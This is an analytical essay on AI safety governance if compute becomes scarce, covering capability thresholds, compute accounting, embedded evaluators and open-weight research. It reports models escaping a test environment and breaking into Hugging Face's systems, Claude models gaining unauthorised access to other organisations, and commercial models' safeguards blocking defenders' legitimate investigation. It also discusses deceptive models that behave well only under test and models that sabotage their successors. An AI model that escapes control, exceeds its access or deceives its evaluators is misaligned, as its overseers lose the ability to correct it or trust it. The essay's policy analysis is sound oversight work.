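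When few places are available for access to frontier models, who counts as a defender matters a great deal. A small hospital buys nearly all its software, so it benefits when its suppliers have access, provided it installs their updates. Direct access would also help it find mistakes in its own network setup. AISI has used frontier models to do this for its own cloud systems at fairly low cost, but it has experts who can judge the results, which most small hospitals lack. A place might do more good at a regional security centre that checks many hospitals' networks than at a single hospital.

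Open-source maintainers have the strongest claim to access, because one repair to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it, including people in countries with no access at all. Anthropic recognised this. It gave open-source security groups $4 million, on top of $100 million in credits for using Mythos across the whole project, according to the law and policy journal Just Security. But a maintainer who already can't keep up gains little from a better way to find flaws. Money for people who can write and check fixes may matter more than access, and funders could provide it even during a chip shortage.

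Foreign utilities are in the weakest position. They benefit from fixes to common programs, but much of a power company's equipment is unusual or specially configured, so nobody else is likely to examine it. The US government has no strong reason to include them on a short list of organizations given access. Attackers can choose targets in any country and have good reason to choose those without access.

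A frontier model's safeguards may block even a defender who has an account. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and spent about two and a half days inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate using commercial frontier models, but those models' safeguards blocked their requests because the evidence resembled an attack. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines. An organisation without suitable chips could not have done this, and a supply shock would make those chips hard to get.

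Critics of defender-first release doubt that it holds attackers back for long. According to the R Street Institute's *Model Panic*, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got results comparable to Mythos's within weeks, using older open-weight models. Uren calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and would rather governments tightened security everywhere.

Supporters reply that even a short delay matters a lot. *Monday AI Radar 21* quotes an estimate that releasing Mythos as an open-weight model would have caused hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, with a substantial chance of about $1 trillion. That estimate is a guess, and it fits poorly with what Vidoc and Aisle achieved. But both sides could be partly right. Security professionals who know where to look can do a lot with a weaker model, while Mythos could carry out complicated attacks with little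 help, which matters more to an unskilled criminal.

If only a few defenders can get access, giving them the best models first still works for software that many organisations share, but it works less well for systems that only one organisation runs. The case for it is also weaker outside cybersecurity, since Heim and Pilz warn that biotechnology may greatly favour attackers even when defenders have better models.

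### Safety rules that begin at a capability level

The leading developers have also published frameworks under which they take on new duties once a model reaches a certain level of capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The current edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four thresholds, two of them for chemical and biological weapons. The triggers that matter most here are these:

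| Trigger | What meets it | What the company undertakes to do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: High, cybersecurity | The model automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of important flaws | Secure the model, guard against misuse before release, and guard against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI: Critical, cybersecurity | Without human help, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems, or it carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
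| OpenAI: Critical, self-improvement | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or it cuts the time for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it took in 2024, for several months | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic: misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely heavily on AI that has enough access and autonomy to commit lasting sabotage | Report on the models' behaviour, the monitoring and the overall risk |
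| Anthropic: automated research | AI could replace all the company's researchers at up to five times their cost, or it doubles the pace of AI progress | Monitor all critical development work and publish risk reports with outside review |

If capability stalls just below a trigger, the duties tied to it never begin. That is reasonable if the danger has stalled too, but danger can grow without a better model. A new harness can make an existing model better at hacking, and a company can give the same model more access to its systems. For this reason, OpenAI treats its test results as a lower bound and reassesses a model when the conditions of its use change significantly. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned AI works better in a stall because it depends partly on how much people rely on the model.

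A supply shock could also hide the AI-driven acceleration that the research triggers are meant to detect. Anthropic illustrates a normal year with a threefold increase in compute and a threefold gain from algorithms, or ninefold progress overall. Doubling that pace would mean 81-fold progress in a year. Suppose that compute stops growing and AI researchers double the pace of algorithmic progress, so that algorithms improve ninefold in a year. Total progress is then the same as in a normal year. That is twice the pace Anthropic would have expected without AI's help, but the policy also requires progress at double the fastest sustained pace seen before AI contributed much, and ninefold progress falls far short of that.

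The other way to meet Anthropic's research threshold has a similar weakness because it depends on price. If AI could replace the company's researchers for exactly what they cost now, a tenfold rise in the price of compute would make the replacement cost ten times as much, and it would no longer count. OpenAI's speed test has the same problem as Anthropic's, but OpenAI's test for a superhuman research scientist depends on neither price nor pace. These judgements are hard even in normal conditions. Anthropic (2026) admitted in February that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out with confidence that a new model had crossed its research threshold, and that doing so took more subjective judgement than it would like.

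A jump past several triggers causes the opposite problem, because the duties take effect before the safeguards are ready. OpenAI's framework treats High self-improvement as an early milestone, when the company makes the investments it will need by the time a model is Critical. Something like a jump has already happened in cybersecurity, where OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High and in August could not rule out that Astra was Critical.

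OpenAI's 2025 framework contained no detailed safeguards for the Critical level. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level, but it announced a revision on 18 August, 11 days after its warning about Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI did slow down. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, kept its largest planned run on hold, and stopped any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Other Astra work continued under those rules. Whether this counts as halting development until the company had specified adequate safeguards depends on whether those rules, which were written in a hurry, were adequate. The company later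 rated Astra as Critical, and by November it had released a successor that it also rates as Critical. A trigger can therefore still make a developer act after a jump in capability, but the developer may have to decide what the trigger requires after the model has passed it.

The frameworks are weakest when a model stays inside the company. Many of OpenAI's duties at the High level apply only before external release, though in cybersecurity the company must also guard against misalignment before large-scale internal use. After the Hugging Face incident, experts quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented those safeguards. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its monitoring did not cover every training run and test in which a model could use tools. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and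 found three cases, going back to April, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations.

Anthropic's policy now covers internal models more directly. If the company determines that a model in internal use poses much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. This duty would still apply if Anthropic stopped releasing models publicly. But it begins only when Anthropic itself makes that determination, and without public users, fewer people could tell that a determination was overdue.

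Narrower access could strengthen these frameworks in one respect. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if a responsible developer paused alone, less careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic now promises to delay only if it has a model that crosses the automated research threshold, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

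If a shock left only two or three developers at the frontier, such evidence might be easier to get, since rivals couldn't catch up by buying chips. But the promise depends on the same research threshold that a shock could obscure, and competitors who stopped releasing models would also be harder to assess. Capability triggers would therefore weaken overall, though those that depend on how a company uses its models would weaken least.

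### Plans that need neither premise

Supporters of nonproliferation want to narrow access to dangerous AI by tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft and building safeguards into the models. None of these steps requires more users or better models. The usual objection is that nonproliferation gets harder every year as the necessary computing gets cheaper. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that controlling nuclear weapons took treaties, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military action, and that it was feasible at all because bombs need enriched uranium.

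A supply shock would make AI chips a little more like uranium, because few new ones would appear and most of the powerful ones would stay in large data centres that inspectors can find. This would make nonproliferation easier, at least for models that need a large cluster. The shock would not remove the gaming chips and downloaded weights already in people's homes, which better algorithms would continue to make more useful.

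Toner mainly objects to trying to stop capabilities from spreading for more than a couple of years, or indefinitely. Toner supports a limited delay, including today's lag between private frontier models and open ones, and notes that many who call for nonproliferation want only a limited delay. A shortage of three to five years would provide such a delay without any new surveillance. To that extent, those who say that narrower access improves safety are right. Whether the world would be safer when the delay ended depends on how much it had prepared by then, and Leicht argues that the division into countries with and without frontier AI would itself be dangerous.

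Slowing development also doesn't depend on wide public use or steadily rising capability. Amodei has proposed that US law include a speed limit to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists this as one of five principles, along with requirements for risk assessment and outside testing. The reasoning is that slower progress gives developers time to find and fix problems before models become too capable to control. A shock would itself slow development somewhat. Mowshowitz agrees with much of the proposal but doubts that careful engineering and moderate caution would be enough. If he is right, extra time would help only if researchers used it to find a better approach.

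A forced slowdown also tempts developers to switch off safety monitoring in a way that a chosen one doesn't. During its August pause, OpenAI extended its monitoring of models at work, and it estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it monitors. A developer that switched off such monitoring would free about a sixth of the compute it uses for inference and monitoring combined. When chips are plentiful, the developer can buy more instead. In a shortage, it would have to take the compute for monitoring from research or from what it sells, and a law that limited only the speed of progress wouldn't stop it from switching the monitoring off.

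## Oversight when only a few developers remain

If a developer short of chips switched off its safety monitoring, outsiders would have to detect it. A supply shock would make this easier in one way, because regulators would have fewer companies and data centres to watch. But many rules and tests apply only when a model goes on sale, and outsiders learn much of what they know about a model by using it. If the few remaining developers kept their best models to themselves, oversight would depend heavily on inspectors whom those developers let in.

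### Finding and counting the chips

Compute is easier to inspect than data or algorithms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons, drawing on 2024 work by Sastry and colleagues. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need buildings that use a great deal of power. Governments can keep advanced chips from particular buyers. And a regulator with the right records can count the operations the chips perform.

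Electricity meters and infrared images can reveal a large data centre but can't show whether it is training an AI model or simulating the climate. Ansari notes that no published study measures how often power readings would raise a false alarm. Cloud companies' billing records are more informative, since they show who used which chips and for how long. Classifiers using power, network and chip activity have identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but only where nobody was trying to fool them.

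A shock should make counting chips easier. In the earlier example, a stock of 100 units loses 10 in a year and gains only 21. A register of every chip, drawn up on the day of the shock, would still cover 90 of the 111 units in use a year later, compared with 90 of 300 without the shock. A developer would also struggle to spread a secret training run across several cloud companies, because few of them would have chips to spare.

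However, billing records don't cover companies that run their own models on their own chips, as Google does. A shortage favours companies that own their chips over those that rent, so the owners might end up with more of the remaining frontier compute, and regulators would have no third party to ask about it.

Engineers have proposed meters built into the chips. Ansari considers these immature and cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. The estimate presumably assumes that new chips keep replacing old ones. If almost no new chips arrived, the meters would reach few data centres, and inspectors would have to rely on the counters in existing chips, which were designed for debugging and not to resist tampering.

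A government that allocated scarce chips could demand inspection in return, and a developer that refused would have nowhere else to buy them. This would give the government only limited power over developers that own their chips. In the example, new chips make up only 21 of the 111 units after a year, so an owner could turn down its allocation and keep most of its compute. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their compute, so they would be in a weaker position if the government also made inspection a condition of renting. The United States tried something similar with Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which required cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities and also required reports on very large clusters. President Trump's administration revoked the order in January 2025, but Ansari takes it as evidence that such reporting is feasible, at least when nobody is trying to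 evade it.

### Thresholds based on training compute

Regulators also need a rule for deciding which models to examine, usually a threshold on the number of operations used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Executive Order 14110 set its threshold at 10^26 (Gupta and Reddie, *The LLM Mirage*, 2026). In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed mandatory outside tests for US models above some compute threshold. Regulators have mostly had to rely on developers' own figures for training compute.

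A fixed compute threshold gradually stops separating the models that matter from the rest. Ansari estimates that frontier training compute doubles about every six months. At that rate, a threshold set at the frontier today would in two years cover models trained with as little as a sixteenth of the frontier's compute. Regulators would have many more models to examine, most of them unremarkable by then.

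Better algorithms cause the opposite problem, because a developer could build a model as capable as those the law was written for and stay below the threshold. If efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year, the range given earlier, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in between 15 months and a little over three years.

The threshold also excludes computing used for inference, even though a model can often do more if it reasons for longer or if many copies work together. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on a set of puzzles, but that spending would not have changed the model's legal status.

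A shortage would slow the first part of this erosion, because a threshold set near the frontier stays there if training runs stop growing. Algorithms would still improve, though perhaps more slowly. Inference would probably matter more than before, at least inside the developers, because a company that can't train a larger model has a strong incentive to get more out of the one it has, and it can reassign chips that were serving customers. Legislators would therefore have to update the threshold less often, but it would be a less reliable guide to which models were dangerous.

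If only a handful of developers remain, a regulator might not need a threshold to find them. It could name the companies and examine what they build and how they use it. That would still leave out small developers, which Gupta and Reddie argue pose much of the danger. Ukraine's army uses models about a thousandth the size of the smallest language models, on hardware roughly 14 times weaker than Nvidia's H200. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on chips that complied with US export controls. These examples are good reasons not to rely on compute to control weapons. They are less relevant to a model that automates AI research or escapes its developer's control, because the models closest to doing either have so far needed a lot of compute.

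### Accounting for what the chips do

A register of chips doesn't show whether a developer is using them to serve customers or to build a more capable model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that developers publish how they divide their compute, so that outsiders can check whether they keep a promise to use less of it for capability research.

The company would start by logging every job its chips run, including the type of chip, the chip-hours used, when the job ran, and who started it. For a research job, the log would include the code and datasets. For a job that runs a model, it would record which model ran and how much text it processed, and keep a transcript unless the customer's contract forbids it. The log would also link related jobs, so an auditor could trace an experiment back to the AI agent that started it.

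Next, the company would convert its various chips into a common unit and classify the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand. Dean and Larsen define capability work broadly. Anything that makes models more capable counts, even if it also makes them safer. They admit that many cases are hard to classify. Their example of a developer that is not holding back looks like this:

| Use of compute | Share |
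|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed back into training | 2% |
| Safeguards against misuse | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle chips | 7% |

The 2% also counts towards capabilities, bringing the total to 66%. In their example of a developer that has agreed to slow down, capability research falls to 20% and customers get 51%.

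About every two weeks, the company would publish a breakdown of its compute use, explaining its methods and estimating the errors, and an outside auditor would check it. The company would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it had not classed as capability work, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute in this category actually went to capability research, the chance that the sample included at least one misclassified project would be 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. If only a fiftieth did, the chance would be about 45% for one report and 91% over four. Someone would still have to recognise from a project's description that it was capability research.

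Dean and Larsen say that this basic version would not work against a company determined to cheat. They estimate that stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6% even then, though this is a projection and not the result of an audit. If it means 6% of all the company's compute, a developer that reported 20% for capability research might be using 26%. Research would then go about 14% faster than the accounts implied, according to Gan's equation, in which the pace of research depends on the square root of its compute. The remaining risks include work recorded in the wrong category, compute that never enters the accounts, and staff who hide things from their own managers. Dean and Larsen want false reports to carry a penalty. They would begin with the framework that developers must publish under SB 53, California's AI transparency law, and move to financial statements or a dedicated regulation.

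Accounts of how developers divide their compute would still work if public release stopped, because they cover internal use. Outsiders would see the share for customers shrink and the share for research grow, which they might otherwise not learn for months. A chip shortage might even simplify the bookkeeping, since the mix of chips would hardly change. But the accounts show only how much effort goes into capability research. A developer with better algorithms could make more progress with the same share, so inspectors would still have to examine the models.

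### Testing models that outsiders can't use

Outside evaluators had limited access even while most models were sold to the public. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, three such evaluators lack the time and access to test models rigorously. They are METR and Apollo Research, which both test frontier models for dangerous behaviour, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

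Until recently, developers often brought in evaluators only when a model was about to go on sale. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at that stage could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also sabotage its successor long before anyone outside the company could use either model. And some risks depend more on the company than on the model, for example on whether its monitoring covers every use and how staff respond to its alarms.

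Models can also sometimes tell when they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that a deceptive model might behave well during the test and differently afterwards. Evaluators therefore want to examine the model's internals as well as its answers, which requires much more from the developer than an ordinary user account.

A more basic problem is that rules tied to release may not cover a model that a developer uses only for its own research. Amodei's June proposal would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. If the developer never released the model, the government would have nothing to block, unless the law counted internal use as deployment.

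Outsiders can assess developers' internal use of AI if the developers cooperate. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR examined the risk that AI agents working inside these companies might start operating without the company's knowledge or control. Having so few leading developers is an advantage here, because one small organisation could cover four of them. But the pilot covered only four weeks and ended in mid-March, before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July.

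### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of controls and audits that it asks of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

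1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they don't hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

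The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that the companies should police themselves. The vice president said the administration prefers to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The text leaves room for later laws. Amodei called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done.

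The accord would still apply if companies stopped releasing models to the public, since it covers training as well as deployment. But it would be harder to tell whether companies were complying. The outside auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, so the public might never hear about a failure. When millions of people use a model, some of them will notice a missing safeguard, but if only staff use it, nobody outside the company would notice.

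Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle did not sign, although they are among the five largest owners of AI compute. Their absence matters little while they mainly rent it out. After a supply shock, they would decide which developers could keep access to chips, and one of them might use the chips for its own frontier models.

### Evaluators inside the company

Two weeks before the accord, Amodei (2026) made a more demanding proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called on frontier developers to host "embedded evaluators", outsiders with lasting access like an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the idea at once, and in November Amodei included it among the five principles he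 wants in US law.

Embedding evaluators with developers depends less on public release than the other arrangements do. The evaluators can watch a model in training and talk to the people who build it, even if the developer never releases it. They can also investigate matters that no outside user could test.

METR's work at Anthropic is the best example so far of outside oversight. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked there for eleven weeks, from August to October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or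 three times.

Anthropic's account in August had been more reassuring. Its public report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it added that the speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks were low in July but finds it plausible that the models of the time had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

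Amodei has more or less conceded the need for this kind of check. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", he wrote (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

The public still had to take much of METR's assessment on trust. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic was entitled to redact anything not already public.

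Anthropic announced narrower terms in mid-October. It can't veto publication and can require redactions only in categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architectures, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Six METR researchers now have company laptops, desks and access to internal tools. It is unclear whether the new terms will let the public see more, since the information an evaluator most needs to discuss is often a commercially valuable secret.

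None of this is a legal requirement yet. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up such evaluation. Anthropic's share is about $200 million a year, or roughly 0.5% of what it was spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

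METR took no payment from Anthropic but did get free use of its models, which it needed mostly to analyse data. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among its requirements for an evaluator, including holding no equity in the company. A compute shortage would put more strain on this arrangement. Free use of a model is a small favour when compute is plentiful, but if the company is turning customers away, it could have sold every hour of computing the evaluator uses, and the evaluator might hesitate to ask for a costly test.

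An evaluator also has less bargaining power when there are fewer developers. Apollo Research argues that outside reviews of training runs make sense because a single team can build expertise and use it at several companies, which works only if such reviews become normal across the industry. An evaluator that works with five developers can risk a dispute with one of them, but if only two remain, losing one would halve its work and remove much of its ability to compare developers.

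### Close supervision or capture

Many people would find a few closely supervised developers safer than dozens that nobody can track. A small team can get to know four companies well, and a government knows whom to call when something goes wrong. METR's pilot and the June directive, which took a leading model off the market within hours, both support this view. Amodei suggests bank supervision and aviation safety as models for oversight, and in both, inspectors work closely with a limited number of large firms.

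Others expect that such inspectors would soon serve the interests of the firms they inspect. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take back. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts people from AI labs. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit.

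METR's published findings answer part of this. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR also disagreed with Anthropic in its November review, and a captured evaluator would not disagree publicly twice within six months. But Gyges is right about authority, because METR can publish its disagreement but can't order Anthropic to do anything. In November METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risks were low, so neither has yet faced the hard case, in which the evaluator concludes that a very profitable model is too dangerous to use.

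The evidence about governments is less encouraging. Gupta and Reddie argue that when rules depend on assets that a few firms control, those firms gain influence over what evidence exists and which kinds of oversight look feasible. They point to the Commerce Department's January 2025 framework for controlling the spread of AI chips and model weights, which a new administration announced within four months that it would drop, citing the burden on industry and harm to diplomatic relations. In December 2025 the government approved sales of H200 chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue. These decisions may reflect an ordinary change of policy after an election rather than regulatory capture, but sharing in the revenue gives the government a financial reason to approve sales.

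A supply shock would multiply such conflicts. The same government might buy AI for its armed forces, protect developers from foreign rivals, decide who gets chips and inspect the resulting AI. Separately, there is a danger that it could use that control for political ends. Even an honest regulator would find it hard to be strict. When the Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline, customers switched to other models. If only two developers were left, closing one might take away half the country's frontier AI, and both companies would know that the government could hardly risk it.

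Aviation shows how oversight can fail in an industry with few companies. The United States has one large maker of airliners, Boeing, and the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The agency had the power to ground the model, and did so for 20 months after the crashes, but it had relied too much on Boeing to know that it should act sooner.

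Having more than one overseer could provide some protection. Amodei wants any federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes weakening developers' liability for harm. Mowshowitz agrees on both points. A company that won over one regulator would then still face others and the courts. But liability would constrain developers less if they stopped releasing models publicly, because fewer people outside the company would be harmed in ways they could detect and prove.

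A government that allocates chips could also give evaluators their own compute, which would make them less dependent on developers. One percent of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 would be about 17,000 H100-equivalents. Evaluators would still need the developer's permission, or a legal right, to run its model on those chips.

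## Independent safety research and open-weight models when compute is scarce

Official evaluators do only a small part of independent safety research. Many outside researchers work at universities or small non-profits, have no contract with a developer, and use whatever chips and models they can get. A chip shortage would immediately raise their costs, and restrictions on new models would keep them from studying the systems that matter most. Open-weight models protect them from the restrictions but only partly from the shortage.

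### What outside researchers need

Interpretability researchers, who explain a model's behaviour from the calculations inside it, need the weights because an API usually returns little more than the model's answers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes this point and adds that published weights let outsiders check a developer's safety claims. But outsiders can't repeat the training without the data and code. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of 16 notable open releases included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

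Other research needs access more than compute. A psychologist studying how a chatbot treats people in distress needs only a paid account, but it has to be with the chatbot that people actually use. A researcher studying whether a company responds to its own safety alarms needs documents, which compute can't replace.

| Kind of research | What it needs | Could it continue on models already published? |
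|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Weights and some compute | Yes |
| Retraining a model to see what goes wrong | Weights and more compute | Yes |
| Testing how a particular frontier model behaves | Paid use of that model | No |
| Having AI agents run experiments | Paid use, or weights and a lot of compute | Yes, with weaker agents |
| Checking a developer's safety claims | Documents and access to the model | Only if the claims concern a published model |

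The United States subsidises researchers' computing through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). Congress approved $30 million to continue it through fiscal 2026. The largest cloud and AI companies planned to invest about $690 billion that year, which CNAS calculates is roughly $23,000 for every NAIRR dollar. The ratio overstates the gap in research spending, since much of the companies' money pays for serving customers.

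It may be fairer to compare what individual researchers can use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported in November that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. At that rate, NAIRR's $30 million budget would cover 12,500 researcher-days, enough for 50 people working 250 days a year, with nothing left for training experiments. The gap is also growing quickly. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. If the median researcher's total AI use doubled six more times, NAIRR's whole budget wouldn't cover one such researcher for a year. Growth that fast can't last long, especially with a fixed stock of chips.

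A lot of published AI research runs on old hardware. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts how often papers name each chip. For 2026 it projects 15,327 mentions of Nvidia's A100, which dates from 2020, 6,557 of the RTX 4090, a gaming card, and only 902 of the Blackwell chips that companies are now installing. These counts cover AI research in general, but they suggest that a university with its own A100s could keep working through a shock much as before, though a group that rents its chips could lose access to them.

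### How far small models can stand in for frontier ones

Researchers with little compute mostly study small models, so it matters whether their findings hold for large ones. In 2025, researchers retrained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also began to express a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is a useful test case. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 open-weight models, the largest with 671 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights).

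GPT-4o showed the same effect, but only two of the 12 open models showed it in both training runs. Those two models each had more than 200 billion parameters. A laboratory that could afford only small models might have concluded that the problem didn't exist.

The same study shows how much researchers can do with access to a model's weights. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of the open models during training and found that the models learned the coding task before they became misaligned. Stopping training early avoided the misalignment and kept an average of 93% of the task performance. They had no access to intermediate copies of GPT-4o, so they tried a much lower learning rate, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment.

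*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relation between size and susceptibility across eight open-weight models. A Ministral model with 14 billion parameters was the most susceptible, well ahead of a Llama model five times its size, while a Qwen model with 27 billion hardly changed. This may not contradict a threshold at 200 billion, since the two most susceptible and the two least susceptible models all have 70 billion parameters or fewer. But that threshold is uncertain, because Schreiber and Goldstein tested only three open models above it. Models of similar size differ a great deal, so a finding from one is weak evidence about another.

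Remedies don't always transfer either. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) described a training method that worked almost perfectly on a model with 4 billion parameters. When Anthropic tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using its production systems, it found no statistically significant improvement. It had tested only one method there and thought the failure might reflect the limits of an early trial.

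A later study had more success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used models with 7 billion parameters or fewer to develop fixes that still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. That is encouraging, but Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, 400 times as many as the largest model they used to develop the fixes.

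Small models are therefore good for inventing methods and working out how a fault arises. They are much less useful for showing that a frontier model doesn't have the fault, so researchers will still need the frontier model itself for that.

### Open-weight models after a shock

Open-weight models are currently only a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on a general index of ability. On 3 December, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

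How far open-weight models lag depends on what one measures. Mozilla cites Epoch AI's average of about four months, while Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. The lag behind the true frontier is probably longer, since developers may have better models that they haven't released.

Chinese developers were still publishing their best announced models in 2026. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 17 July and published the weights ten days later. In August, Alibaba said it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its most powerful model, within about a week (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*). Moonshot published K3.1 Pro on 4 November, nearly three weeks after China's government had proposed export controls on some AI models. Outsiders can't tell whether either company is keeping a better model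 private.

Open-weight models would remain available for study after a supply shock, since nobody can recall published weights, but few people could run the largest ones. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) puts Kimi K3 at 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights would fill the memory of 20 Nvidia H200 chips. Compressed to half a byte each, they would still need ten chips, more than a standard eight-chip server holds. A model with 27 billion parameters, compressed the same way, fits on a gaming graphics card.

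New releases might stop, but Moonshot's experience suggests that scarcity can also be a reason to publish. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that three days after unveiling K3, the company stopped accepting new subscribers because it had run out of computing capacity. It still released the model, which let other companies run it on their own chips and gave Moonshot users it couldn't have served itself.

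This works when one company is short of chips and others have some to spare. After a worldwide shock, the companies that might have hosted the model would be short too, so Moonshot would have less reason to give it away, and it would also struggle to train a successor. Governments might also intervene. Mozilla reports that the US government debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, but a government that came to see chips and models as strategic assets might decide differently.

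If releases did stop, the lag would grow by a day each day for as long as closed models kept improving. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out, and 29 days later it was 93 days behind. Three years into a shortage, outsiders might be studying models more than three years old, although the gap in ability would be smaller than that suggests if the frontier had also slowed. Interpretability researchers could still develop their methods on the old models, but those models would become less and less useful for learning what current systems do.

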